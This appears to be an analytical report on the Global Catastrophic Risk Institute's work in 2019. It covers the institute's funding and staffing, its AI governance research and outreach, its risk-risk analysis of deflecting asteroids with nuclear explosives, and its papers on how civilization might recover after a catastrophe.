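# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2019: work, plans and fundraising

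## GCRI at the start of 2019: purpose, staff and money

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small American think tank that studies events that could severely harm human civilization worldwide. Seth Baum, its executive director, founded it in 2011 with Tony Barrett. For several years through 2018, it ran on $100,000 to $150,000 a year. In 2019 it tried to grow. The money for this came mainly from donors who wanted work on artificial intelligence (AI), although Baum and Barrett had set GCRI up to study and compare many risks.

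A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would severely harm human civilization across the world. Standard examples are nuclear war, a large asteroid impact and the loss of control over a very capable AI system. The term covers catastrophes that leave survivors as well as human extinction. "Existential risk" usually means the risk of extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's prospects, but the line between the two terms is not sharp. Answering questions on the online forum of effective altruism (a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good), Baum (2015) explained that GCRI concentrated on catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm, which he thought was close to some uses of "existential risk". On its website, GCRI uses a looser wording that doesn't mention permanence: events that could significantly harm or even destroy civilization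 at the global scale.

The choice of wording affects what people work on. If a war killed most people and the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries, it would clearly be a global catastrophe under the looser wording, but perhaps not under the stricter one. Nobody knows how well survivors would do, so GCRI made the question one of its research topics.

In *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor*, Baum traced the idea for GCRI to a conversation with Barrett at the 2010 meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis, the field's main professional society. GCRI's work reflects that origin. Its founders wanted to study the largest harms using risk analysis, which estimates how probable a harm is and how bad it would be, and decision analysis, which uses such estimates to compare possible actions.

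GCRI had no central office, so its people worked from wherever they lived. It was not a separate legal body but was, and remains, a project of Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs (SEE), a California charity that takes small projects under its own tax status and does their administration. *Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs*, a short profile of the charity from the University of Washington, describes such projects as extensions of SEE's mission, not separate organizations. SEE charges 6.5% of every donation for its services, a rate also listed in the Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs*, so GCRI received $93,500 from a gift of $100,000.

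GCRI's plans for 2019 covered seven topics: the aftermath of global catastrophe, artificial intelligence, cross-risk evaluation and prioritization, nanotechnology, nuclear war, risk and decision analysis, and solutions and strategy. Cross-risk evaluation and prioritization means comparing different catastrophic risks and judging actions that affect several of them. One of Baum's examples is nuclear power, which could lower the risk from climate change but raise the risk of nuclear war, so the two effects have to be compared. He called this topic the conceptual heart of GCRI and reported that it had never received any significant funding. Nanotechnology was in an even worse state, with so few people working on its long-term forms that a journal published a paper by Baum and a colleague after one peer review instead of the usual two or three.

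### The record of 2018

GCRI published six research papers in 2018. One modeled the probability of nuclear war and another modeled its impacts. In GCRI's *2018 Annual Report* (2018), Baum wrote that he believed these models were the most detailed ever published in the open literature. *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* considered whether preventing extinction should take priority over preventing catastrophes that leave survivors. A fourth used the uncertain human toll of asteroid impacts to make a broader point about making decisions under uncertainty. The other two were about skepticism and misinformation concerning artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

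The year's largest outreach effort concerned AI and national security. GCRI joined numerous discussions with senior congressional staff and other policy insiders, and helped colleagues from other groups take part. Baum reported that the discussions had a tangible effect, mainly by making participants more concerned about harmful unintended consequences of AI. He may well be right, but he named no office, bill or hearing, and such conversations are mostly private, so this claim, unlike the six papers, rests on his word.

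This work took the equivalent of about 1.5 full-time workers and about $140,000, or roughly $93,000 per full-time worker, including all other expenses. According to GCRI's account of its finances, Baum worked full-time, often for much less than the market rate. Barrett, the director of research, and Robert de Neufville, a political scientist and the director of communications, worked part-time for GCRI and earned most of their income in jobs unrelated to global catastrophe. GCRI spent everything it had each year. Baum quoted an outside analysis that had called the budget "shockingly low considering their productivity".

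The praise seems fair, but it is an unreliable guide to what a larger GCRI would produce per dollar. Costs were low partly because Baum gave up pay, and a bigger institute could not run on that. On the other hand, Baum said that having little money also led to wasted effort, because he spent a good deal of his time raising funds and doing chores that he would have done better to pay someone else to do.

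### The case for growth

In late 2018 GCRI reorganized to prepare for growth. It cut its leadership team to Baum, Barrett and de Neufville, dropped its rosters of associates and junior associates, and set up a council of senior advisors. It then added Jared Brown as an advisor on government affairs. Brown had until recently worked at the Congressional Research Service, which prepares research for members of Congress.

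Brown's appointment fits Baum's main claim, that a limited ability to turn understanding into action held back GCRI's impact more than a lack of understanding did. Baum thought the same was true of everyone working on these risks. He offered little evidence beyond GCRI's year in Congress and similar observations by others. The claim also conflicts somewhat with the research plans he published at about the same time. In them he warned that without cross-risk evaluation the field was "largely flying blind", which seems to describe a lack of understanding.

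Both can be true, I would have to grant, only if they concern different decisions.

Baum wanted GCRI both to talk to officials and to build models, and counted its freedom to switch between outreach and research as one of its strengths. An analyst may know enough about nuclear winter to brief an official and still not know whether a donor's next million should go to nuclear winter or to AI, a question that calls for people who build models.

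Even if action is the bottleneck, that alone doesn't show that GCRI in particular should grow, and Baum gave other reasons for this. GCRI combined risk analysis and social science with policy contacts, and it was independent and based in the United States. Because it had no office, it could hire senior people who were unwilling to move. While recruiting for itself, it would also find people for other organizations. With more funding, it could also advise donors on where to give, which it hesitated to do while short of money because of the conflict of interest. This last reason is weaker than the others, since a well-funded institute still wants its grants renewed.

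Baum first explained donors' failure to fund a larger GCRI as a chicken-and-egg problem, in which an organization often has to be large to attract the money that would make it large. He asked donors to consider what GCRI could do with more money rather than what it had received before. The request is reasonable, but a weak small organization faces the same problem and can give the same explanation. The argument therefore gives donors a reason to consider GCRI, but they still have to judge its work.

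Baum's second answer was that few funders supported this kind of work. The National Science Foundation and other US government programs generally preferred risks they considered more probable and less speculative, and the Department of Homeland Security program that had once supported GCRI was no longer active. His third was that funding for catastrophic risk was almost always for one specific risk. GCRI had raised more in recent years by emphasizing AI and nuclear weapons, but this left less room for the comparisons between risks that it most wanted to make. Baum added that he had not always been the most capable fundraiser.

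The goal he set was $1.5 million, enough to employ Baum, Barrett and de Neufville full-time for three years and leave a modest discretionary budget for further hires, contract work and other expenses. That is $500,000 a year, about three and a half times the 2018 budget, and GCRI had never raised more than about $200,000 in a year. The plan would have doubled the staff from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time people to three. It would also have raised funding per person from $93,000 in 2018 to about $167,000 a year, before subtracting SEE's fee and the discretionary budget. The increase would have paid for new work and ended the subsidy from Baum's pay.

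### Irlam's gift and the staff of 2019

The first large contribution was $250,000 from an individual donor, Gordon Irlam. It covered a sixth of the goal and was more than GCRI had raised in any previous year. In a statement that GCRI published with the news, Irlam said he gave because GCRI did solid work on vitally important topics, was one of the only US organizations working on them, and had managed on a very small budget. He expected advanced AI to have a profound effect on society. He hoped GCRI could expand its research and outreach to help shape how society and companies respond to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

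Irlam counted GCRI's small budget in its favor, as Baum had been asking donors to do. But the gift was only for AI, so it also reflected the preference for single risks that Baum had complained about. It supported six AI projects, and most of it paid for Baum's and de Neufville's work during 2019. The gift had a large effect on the year's agenda. According to GCRI's *2019 Annual Report* (2019), AI was the primary focus because most of the funding was for AI, and GCRI did no work that year on nanotechnology or on the aftermath of catastrophe.

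The annual budget rose to about $250,000. In 2019 de Neufville began working for GCRI full-time, which gave it two full-time leaders instead of one. Barrett was still part-time. Baum wrote of having been able to "hire" de Neufville, but he had been involved in GCRI since 2013 and had been its director of communications since 2016. De Neufville needed a while to get up to speed, which Baum gave as one of several reasons for a thin year of publications.

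When Baum announced Irlam's gift, he named a full-time post for Barrett as the next fundraising priority, possibly along with another senior hire whom he could discuss only in private. Barrett's post was probably never funded, since Baum reported no such appointment at the end of 2019. In January 2020 GCRI used a new donation to advertise for a junior research assistant and project manager. McKenna Fitzgerald took the job (GCRI 2020). GCRI may have hired at the junior level simply because a junior post costs less than a senior one.

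Money from Irlam later paid for some of Barrett's work. Baum wrote in GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021) that Barrett began outreach at the start of that year to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency then drafting a framework for managing the risks of AI. The outreach went well enough to attract additional funding, but Barrett continued it through positions at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate nonprofit. De Neufville left GCRI in December 2021, three years after Baum had proposed to employ all three leaders full-time. Barrett remained director of research until late 2024, when he took a job at the Department of Homeland Security, according to GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024).

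## Research and outreach on artificial intelligence

AI was GCRI's main focus in 2019, but only one of the five publications it listed for the year was a paper on AI. Most of the governance and ethics research Irlam funded was still in draft or peer review at the end of the year, and the papers that most closely match it came out in 2021.

GCRI counted one AI paper for 2019, the book chapter *Lessons for artificial intelligence from other global risks* by Baum, de Neufville and colleagues (2022). It announced the chapter in the second half of 2019, but the book did not come out until April 2022. GCRI had similarly counted *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* for 2018, although the journal issue is dated 2019. By formal publication date, GCRI's *Publications* page lists no AI papers for 2019.

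In its year-end report, GCRI attributed the low count partly to timing. It had published nearly all of its 2018 work in 2018, and journals were still reviewing many of the papers it worked on in 2019. For a couple of years it had also been writing more slowly to keep its standards up, and it now thought it "may have been too cautious". The third reason it gave was the time de Neufville needed to settle in.

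Baum's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a seminar on "intermediate-term" AI that he gave at the University of California, Berkeley, in June 2019. A year later he published *Medium-term artificial intelligence and society*, in which he proposed the medium term as common ground for people who worry about today's AI and people who worry about the far more capable systems that may come later.

For the projects that Irlam funded, timing explains less. The journal that published the paper on corporate governance received it on April 30, 2021, sixteen months after 2019 ended, and the paper discusses events of 2020. GCRI also expected several works by de Neufville to appear in 2020, but the only one in GCRI's (2020) list for that year was a magazine essay on the pandemic. COVID-19 may well have slowed the work, but much of the 2019 research seems to have been further from publication than GCRI thought.

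### Six projects for two people

There is a simpler explanation, which GCRI did not give: Baum and de Neufville had six projects to do in one year. If they had done nothing else all year, each project would have had four months of one person's time. In fact they also wrote about other risks, raised money and ran an advising program. When it announced Irlam's gift, GCRI described the projects in terms that come down to these questions:

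- Corporate governance: how can for-profit companies come to handle the risks of AI better?
- National security: what risks arise when militaries and security agencies take up AI?
- Anthropocentrism in AI ethics: how far does AI ethics favor humans, and how should it treat that favoritism?
- Collective action: how can rival groups avoid a race in which they cut corners on safety in order to build AI first?
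- Risk governance: what can experience with other risks teach about governing catastrophic risk, and AI in particular?
- Talent: how can GCRI find, train and mentor people who want to work on AI and catastrophic risk?

GCRI works mainly on the social side of AI because a safe design helps only if people use it, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* page. None of this work is technical research on making AI systems safe. The talent project became the advising program. "Lessons" fits the risk governance project best, though GCRI did not assign it to any project.

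### What the "Lessons" chapter takes from four other risks

Researchers have studied AI risk for only a short time. Biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids have longer records of scientists, companies and governments addressing a danger or failing to. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett examined these four risks in a chapter written with Gary Ackerman, a GCRI senior advisor. They traced how action on each risk came about, especially how experts reached agreement and how stakeholders helped or hindered action.

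Biotechnology is relevant because, like AI, it is dangerous but has many good uses. GCRI's *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, a summary by de Neufville, highlights two episodes. The first is a 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where biologists met to decide how to safely continue recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms. Scientists had paused some of these experiments until then. The second is the continuing dispute over gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities to study it, sometimes making it more dangerous. Future disputes over AI could resemble either episode.

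The people at the Asilomar biotechnology meeting were mostly academics in a fairly small field, and few of them had anything to sell. A voluntary pause is much easier under those conditions than among large companies with products on the market. People also disagree about whether the biotechnology record is a model of responsible science or a warning about who gets to write the rules. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) draws on that record to criticize the Asilomar AI principles, which it classes as industry-driven, although a nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, put them forward.

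AI and nuclear weapons could both matter enormously to the major military powers, so the race to build the first atomic bomb may show what a race to build AI would be like. The United States began its bomb project because it feared that Germany would build one first, and continued after Germany was no longer a competitor. This is a worrying precedent because it suggests that a race can continue after the original reason for it is gone. The comparison is less useful for controlling AI. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and which inspectors can count, whereas anyone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, but they have many ordinary uses. Also, governments ran the early bomb programs, while companies lead AI development.

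The chapter uses global warming to illustrate the role of corporations. Both AI and global warming pose risks that come partly from powerful companies seeking profit, and AI companies could try to play down the danger as the fossil fuel industry has. Baum had already written about this possibility in his 2018 papers on skepticism and misinformation. Agreement among climate scientists was not enough to overcome the industry's resistance. This fits a more general lesson in the chapter, that people's incentives and their cultural and intellectual leanings affect how they see a risk, perhaps most when its size is uncertain.

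By that reasoning, AI should be a harder case than climate because its risks are more uncertain. Companies' motives are also harder to judge. Once climate scientists broadly agreed, an oil company that denied the problem was contradicting the experts. Experts on AI still disagree about catastrophe, so a company that doubts the danger may be protecting its profits or may simply agree with some of the experts, and the climate precedent gives no easy way to tell which.

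Asteroids are the hopeful case, because policymakers learned to take them seriously even though the subject had long had a "giggle factor". This is encouraging for AI, since an AI catastrophe can also sound like a film plot. But another of the chapter's general lessons is that efforts to reduce a global risk often depend on support from the people who stand to lose by them, and hardly anyone loses when astronomers search for asteroids. Scientists can also use craters and orbits to estimate how often large asteroids strike, and they have nothing comparable for AI. The asteroid case therefore shows that a field can overcome ridicule, but not that it can overcome serious opposition, which efforts to reduce AI risk would probably have to do.

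The remaining general lessons are that the extreme severity of a risk may not be enough to make people act, and that wider social and political conditions heavily affect both the risks and the efforts to reduce them. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) supports the first lesson with different cases. It concludes that lasting rules rarely come from foresight and more often follow a failure, as international nuclear safety norms followed Chernobyl and the Basel III banking rules followed the 2007–08 financial crisis. This pattern is worrying for AI, since the first loss of control might leave nobody able to write rules. Asteroids look like an exception, but guarding against them costs relatively little.

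The lessons come from four cases that the researchers chose, and they are hedged with words like "may" and "often", so it would be hard to find a fifth risk that contradicted them. They are most useful for checking a proposed AI policy, for instance by asking whether it relies only on the severity of the risk to persuade people, and who would lose by it. The chapter also supports GCRI's belief that people who study one risk can learn from another, but it is not a cross-risk evaluation, which would need estimates of how large the risks are.

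### Later papers from the projects

Three 2021 papers closely match three of the 2019 projects. Irlam donated again for AI work in 2020 and 2021, so more than one year's funding probably contributed to these papers.

The link is clearest for corporate governance. GCRI planned the 2019 project as a follow-up to the papers about skepticism and misinformation, and it described the same papers as part of the foundation for *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021) in its post on that paper. Baum wrote the 2021 paper with two people from outside GCRI, Peter Cihon, an independent consultant, and Jonas Schuett of the Legal Priorities Project. They believed it was the first survey of its subject.

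Cihon, Schuett and Baum ask what different people can do to make companies govern AI better, without waiting for a new institution that brings everyone together. Managers, workers and investors can act from inside the company. Business partners, competitors, industry consortia, nonprofits, the public, the media and governments can act from outside. For example, investors can vote on shareholder resolutions or sue, and governments can attach conditions to what they buy. The authors reject the view that a company should aim only to maximize profits for shareholders, but otherwise take no side on what the public interest is. They argue that an effort affects actual AI systems only if it changes at least one stage in a system's life, from research and design through testing and launch to operation.

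Their main claim is that these groups often do best when they act together. A summary in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* has the same emphasis, but Schuett wrote it, so it is not an outside opinion. In one of the cases offered as evidence, workers at Google leaked information about Project Maven, a US Defense Department project to classify drone video, and signed an open letter after the press reported on it. Google's managers withdrew from the project in 2018. In another, nonprofits' research on facial recognition contributed to activism by workers and investors, and several companies, including Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, stopped supplying the technology to police during the 2020 protests against racism and police brutality. A third case is OpenAI's decision in 2019 to release its language model GPT-2 in stages, reviewing the effects of each stage before the next.

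These cases show that pressure can change what a company does, but not whether it makes the world safer. The Defense Department continued Maven with other contractors, so Google's exit may have changed who did the work more than what was done. GCRI acknowledged that the paper does not evaluate how effective particular interventions are, and suggested this as a topic for future research. The omission matters more for GCRI than it would for most groups, because GCRI specializes in estimating how much different actions reduce a risk. A worker or donor who reads the survey still has to guess which of the many options to try first, although someone had to list the options before anyone could compare them.

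The paper also contains a factual error. To argue that companies matter, Cihon, Schuett and Baum wrote that corporate researchers in the United States published over 50% more AI papers than academics in 2018. GCRI posted a correction in October 2021, stating that academics publish substantially more. The argument still holds, because GCRI had a better figure showing that companies run about half of the projects trying to build artificial general intelligence.

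Baum and Schuett returned to the topic that November in a post on the effective altruism movement's forum. According to GCRI, they argued that people concerned with the long-term effects of AI had neglected corporate governance and that these people could take workable steps on it. Baum and Schuett had also published a paper with Cihon and Moritz Kleinaltenkamp on certification, in which an outside body vouches for qualities of an AI system or company that a buyer cannot easily see.

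De Neufville and Baum's *Collective action on artificial intelligence* (2021) discusses AI races. Two companies may both hurry, even if they would prefer that both took their time over safety, because each does better by hurrying whatever the other does. Social scientists have studied the same problem in fisheries and pastures, where each user gains by taking more but all lose when the stock runs out. The 2019 project was meant to apply this research on shared resources to AI. The paper is a primer and literature review, and its main argument is that writers on AI had paid too little attention to the social science of collective action. It covers three kinds of remedy: government regulation, private markets, and rules that communities make for themselves.

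Rules that a group makes for itself tend to work best when the group is small and its members can watch one another. AI development was far from meeting these conditions. A GCRI survey published in 2020 by McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum found 72 projects in 37 countries that were trying to develop artificial general intelligence. Corporate projects that said they aimed to benefit humanity were active on safety, but most academic projects and small private companies were not. An agreement among those corporate projects alone might have covered the projects most likely to succeed, but it would have left out much of the field.

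The anthropocentrism project grew out of a paper by Baum on social choice ethics, the idea that an AI system should follow the combined ethical views of society. Whoever builds such a system has to decide whose views count, which raises the question of how to treat beings that cannot state a view. Andrea Owe, a research associate at GCRI, extended this work with Baum in *Moral consideration of nonhumans in the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021). They documented how much attention AI ethics gave to nonhumans and argued that it should give more, because nonhumans such as animals merit moral consideration in their own right. On this view, statements of AI principles should mention nonhumans as well as benefit to humanity.

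Outside evidence supports Owe and Baum's claim that AI ethics neglects nonhumans. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) counts only five papers in AI ethics that take animals into account and argue for widening the field's moral scope, including theirs. Through 2023 they published four more pieces on nonhumans, the environment and sustainability, one of them with the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. In 2022 Baum gave a seminar called "Nonhuman-compatible AI" at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

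The project with the least obvious connection to catastrophe led to the most publications. Under Owe and Baum's ethics, the connection is that a very powerful AI system that served only human interests could do enormous harm to everything else. A donor who cares only about human survival would have less reason to value this result.

### Outreach to governments and companies

The national security project produced the least published work, and GCRI lists no later paper devoted to it. It seems to have consisted mostly of conversations, as did much of GCRI's other AI work in 2019.

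GCRI's most specific government outreach concerned the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which the governments of France and Canada had proposed and which later became the Global Partnership on AI. GCRI took part in conversations about the panel's design. It reported that it made valuable contributions because it knew both AI and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the body that assesses climate research for governments. That background was relevant, but GCRI did not report what it recommended, to whom, or whether anyone took the advice. The change from "panel" to "partnership" may mean that the founders moved away from the climate model, but readers can't judge whether GCRI succeeded without knowing which side it argued for.

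GCRI also joined discussions about what AI could mean for nuclear weapons policy and environmental policy, where its work across several subjects should have helped. In 2020 it approached the IEEE, an association of engineers that was developing a technical standard on AI governance, and the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The approach to the commission is the clearest sign that the national security project continued, though GCRI again did not report what resulted from the contact.

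The corporate governance project was supposed to begin with outreach to people at AI companies. GCRI said it took part in conversations about how to encourage companies to develop AI safely when their financial interests may diverge from the public good, but it named no company. The Future of Life Institute (2019) published participant biographies for its Beneficial AGI conference that January, including those of Baum and a research assistant at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Baum therefore had at least one opportunity to meet people from the industry, though there is no record of what, if anything, he discussed with them.

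GCRI explained that its outreach often happens in private conversations, which it could not report in full. This is reasonable, because officials and employees will say less if they expect to read about the conversation in a think tank's annual report. But it also leaves donors unable to judge whether the conversations were useful, and GCRI had told them that turning research into action was where it most needed to grow. It could have told them a little more without breaking confidences, such as the number of meetings, the kinds of organization involved, or the text of any advice it was free to release. It published similar figures for its advising program.

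## Nuclear weapons, asteroids and the comparison of risks

The other four publications that GCRI listed for 2019 were about asteroids, nuclear war or catastrophic risk in general. Three were short. The fourth, a paper by Baum in *Risk Analysis*, was GCRI's only full-length journal article of the year and its best example of the cross-risk work that donors seldom funded. GCRI's growth in 2019 contributed little to the paper, since GCRI had worked on it the year before.

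The paper is about whether to have a program to deflect asteroids with nuclear explosives. Such a program could prevent an impact, but it could also make nuclear war or another violent conflict more likely. Risk analysts call this a risk-risk tradeoff, and Baum's example of nuclear power is another.

Nuclear explosives are attractive for deflecting asteroids because they provide a large push for their weight. Changing an asteroid's speed by one to several centimeters per second is usually enough to make it miss the Earth. According to *Nuclear Devices for Planetary Defense* (2020), a nuclear payload of about 550 kilograms could change the speed of an asteroid 560 meters wide by 6.5 to 16.5 centimeters per second. The main alternative, ramming the asteroid with spacecraft, would take 605,900 kilograms of spacecraft for a similar push, about 1,100 times as much.

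Ramming may be good enough for smaller asteroids or those that astronomers find early. But in a planning exercise about an imaginary asteroid, SMPAG (2025), an advisory group of space agencies, warned that delay could leave nuclear devices as the only workable option. Nobody knows how well they would work. Palmer (2025) explains that a test in space would violate the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and that a failed launch could scatter radioactive material in the atmosphere.

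### Working through the tradeoff

Baum's rule is that, in terms of risk, the program is worth having only if it lowers the asteroid risk by more than it raises the risk of violent conflict. To apply the rule, an analyst needs to know the size of both risks, the share of the asteroid risk that the program would remove, and the program's effect on the risk of violent conflict.

Asteroid risk is perhaps the best quantified global catastrophic risk, according to Baum's GCRI summary of the paper *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*. The quantification is weakest on how an impact would affect people. Analysts often assume that impacts above a certain size would cause a global catastrophe, but Baum (2018) argued that this threshold is deeply uncertain and may not exist.

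The program's benefit also depends on whether other methods could deflect an asteroid. If ramming the asteroid would have worked, the nuclear program adds no benefit.

Conflict is harder to quantify because it depends on politics. Baum considered how the program might affect it by changing the prospects for nuclear disarmament or the chance that someone uses nuclear weapons in violence.

To illustrate the rule, suppose that asteroid risk is a thousandth of nuclear war risk and that the program would halve asteroid risk. That reduction equals 0.05% of nuclear war risk, so the program would do net harm if it raised nuclear war risk by more than 0.05%. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the break-even point would be a rise to 1.0005%, or one extra war every 200,000 years.

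More generally, if A is the asteroid risk and N is the nuclear risk, a program that cuts A by a fraction *a* and raises N by a fraction *n* is worth having only when *a* × A is greater than *n* × N. The program may not halve asteroid risk, as assumed here. If other methods could already remove four-fifths of that risk, and the nuclear program halved only what remained, the break-even value of *n* would fall from 0.05% to 0.01%.

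Nobody can estimate the risk of nuclear war to within 0.05%, or anything close to it. So the asteroid side of the calculation decides the matter only if the program has almost no effect on nuclear war. Otherwise what counts is the direction of that effect, as the same illustrative figures show:

| Program's effect on nuclear war risk | Net change in the two risks together, as a share of nuclear war risk |
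|---|---|
| Rises by 1% | Rises by 0.95% |
| Rises by 0.05% | No change |
| No effect | Falls by 0.05% |
| Falls by 1% | Falls by 1.05% |

It isn't obvious whether nuclear weapons raise or lower the risk from major war. They make such a war more severe, but they may also deter countries from starting one. If they tripled the harm from a major war and halved its probability, they would raise the risk by half. If they tripled the harm but cut the probability to a quarter, they would lower the risk by a quarter. People who agree about asteroids can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the program if they disagree about deterrence.

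### What Baum concluded

Baum judged, with low confidence, that nuclear deflection of asteroids would tend to increase risk overall. He called the paper a first attempt and expected that later work might disagree with it.

Even a judgment held with low confidence can be enough to base a decision on. Suppose someone thought that the program would either raise nuclear war risk by 1% or lower it by 1%, and put the chance of a rise at 52.5%. The average effect would be a rise of 0.05%, which is the break-even point in the example. But a small change of view could reverse such a slight lean, and Baum's own view seems to have shifted. He wrote in *Should Nuclear Devices Be Used to Stop Asteroids?* in 2015 that a stockpile reserved for asteroids did not, at first glance, seem likely to interfere with disarmament, and that it "merits serious consideration".

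GCRI's annual report told donors that nuclear deflection "may still bring a net decrease in risk". This is consistent with the paper, which reached no firm conclusion, but a donor who read only the annual report would not have learned that its author leaned towards the opposite view.

The worry about disarmament has some basis. In 2005, Congress ordered a NASA study of ways to deflect asteroids, and Scientific American presented the study as a counterargument to calls for a world free of nuclear weapons. But Baum later wrote in GCRI's *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions*, a summary of a 2021 paper, that a deflection program would conflict with disarmament only in future decades, if countries had by then given up most of their nuclear weapons. That makes sense, because a few devices set aside for asteroids hardly matter while countries have thousands of warheads.

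For now, the main remaining concern is that a peaceful use of nuclear weapons might weaken the taboo against them. The 2021 paper gives a way to weigh this alongside treaty violations, asteroid risk and the risk of nuclear attack, but anyone using it must still judge how much the taboo would weaken and how much that would raise the chance of war.

The same paper deals with a danger that involves no such tradeoff. A government could mistake an asteroid exploding in the atmosphere for a nuclear attack and launch what it believed was retaliation. GCRI's earlier research had found 15 false alarms about nuclear attacks, none of which involved an actual explosion. Baum added seven past events that could have set off a war in this way. In the latest, in 2018, an asteroid released 173 kilotons of energy above the Bering Sea, and the US military assessed it as a possible nuclear event.

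This danger depends much less on an asteroid's size. Baum's 2018 paper proposed that policy should take account of asteroids 100 meters wide because of their effects on the global environment, but of asteroids only one meter wide because they could lead to accidental nuclear war. Detecting incoming objects and warning militaries and political leaders about them lowers the risk of war without adding to any nuclear stockpile, so countries can do this without first settling the argument over deterrence. Detection and warning are probably the most useful practical advice from GCRI's work on asteroids.

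### Two conferences that rarely share experts

The 2021 paper began as a talk at the Planetary Defense Conference in the spring of 2019. About 300 astronomers, engineers, emergency experts and others met near Washington and worked through a scenario in which an asteroid 100 to 300 meters wide had a 1% chance of hitting the Earth in 2027 (Couronne 2019). Shortly afterwards, Baum went to the United Nations for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Baum recalled that people at the asteroid conference treated him as an expert on nuclear weapons, while those at the treaty conference treated him as an expert on asteroids.

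This is good evidence for Baum's conclusion that people who work on different catastrophic risks rarely share what they know, but weaker evidence that either group acted on what he told them. GCRI reported that the magazine *Cosmos* covered the asteroid talk, but reported no change in policy from either meeting. Its other outreach on nuclear weapons in 2019 included a talk at a workshop for journalists. It also planned a session on global catastrophic risk, chaired by Barrett, for the December meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis.

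### Getting numbers, and getting people to use them

Baum (2019) wrote *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* for decision analysts, at the invitation of their professional society. The paper considers how to estimate the probability of a nuclear war between nuclear powers, which has never happened. Modern civilization has never collapsed, so there are no past cases to count. There is also an observation selection effect, because if a catastrophe had already destroyed civilization, we might not be here to record it. The absence of past collapses is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

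Some decisions can be made without numbers. Baum's example is turning off the light when leaving a room, which saves money and very slightly reduces global warming, with almost no downside. Numbers matter when attention and money are scarce, or when an action could reduce one serious harm but increase another. For instance, restricting advanced AI might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also deprive people of a technology that could reduce other catastrophic risks.

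Analysts can still use near misses, the physics of how a catastrophe would unfold, signs that a risk is changing, and expert opinion. GCRI's model of nuclear war separates intentional war, in which leaders decide to strike first, from inadvertent war, in which they mistake something else for an attack. For the model, GCRI collected 60 incidents that may have threatened to become nuclear war.

The incidents differ enormously in how close they came to war. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 clearly came closer than the false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018, when someone with the authority to launch would have had to act in the 38 minutes before a correction went out. How much closer is hard to say because the historical record is ambiguous and scholars disagree about it, so GCRI had left that step for later work. Sixty incidents are much better than none, but they are too few to detect a change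 of 0.05%.

GCRI uses risk and decision analysis but has called it "somewhat controversial in our own minds" in its paper *The Role of Risk and Decision Analysis in Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction*.

The other challenge Baum raises is that good analysis may have no users. Risk agencies mostly deal with local and more probable harms, and the leaders of nuclear-armed states don't generally think in terms of risk analysis. Analysts often study global catastrophe without anyone having asked them to. GCRI responds directly by explaining why these risks matter. It also looks for actions that reduce catastrophic risk while serving decision-makers' existing goals, an indirect approach it calls mainstreaming. Warning militaries about incoming asteroids is a natural candidate, because they don't want to mistake one for an attack and start a war.

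Mainstreaming works only where the two sets of aims overlap. A government that relies on nuclear deterrence won't disarm just because disarmament would also serve another of its aims. Baum wanted analysts to study the people and institutions that make such decisions as well as the risks, although he admitted that this makes an already difficult job harder.

### Extinction and catastrophes with survivors

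The direct approach also depends on reaching a general audience, and two short pieces from 2019 were written for one. In *Science*, Baum reviewed *End Times*, a book by the journalist Bryan Walsh that covers asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear war, global warming, disease, biotechnology, and artificial and extraterrestrial intelligence. He called it a "highly readable account" of the field. The book discusses GCRI's work, so Baum was not a fully independent reviewer, but his review appeared in one of the world's leading journals and reached many scientists who had probably not encountered the subject before.

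The other piece, an essay for BBC Future, was about how a catastrophe would affect the long-term future. In a passage that GCRI quoted, Baum wrote that if humanity fails to avoid catastrophes or recover from them, "the harm could be permanent". The BBC invited the essay after the paper it draws on, *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, appeared in 2018.

Both reflect a dispute about whether extinction deserves far more weight than a catastrophe that leaves survivors. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risk, has described the argument that it does, which it associated with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and some others. According to this argument, the value of the very long-term future outweighs everything else, and humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction, so preventing extinction is overwhelmingly more important than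 preventing other catastrophes. Open Philanthropy did not adopt this view for its own work.

In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) questioned the claim about recovery. For illustration, they assumed an ethical view that counts everyone's welfare equally, whenever they live. Some of the 14 authors reject this view, and two of them worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.

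Survivors would first have to keep or regain agriculture. Humans have had roughly modern minds for about 300,000 years. There were three warm intervals between ice ages in that time, and humans developed agriculture only in the latest. That suggests, very roughly, that one warm interval in three is suitable for agriculture. Survivors would have advantages over the first farmers, including books and much better crops, and the authors thought it fairly unlikely that agriculture would be lost permanently.

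They were much less confident about industry, which has developed independently only once, in Britain. China and Rome had advanced agricultural societies with large trading networks and never industrialized. Survivors would also lack the most accessible fossil fuels, which people have already burned, but they could use wind and water power and take metal from ruined cities. Baum and colleagues tentatively judged that industry, once lost, was about as likely to stay lost as to return.

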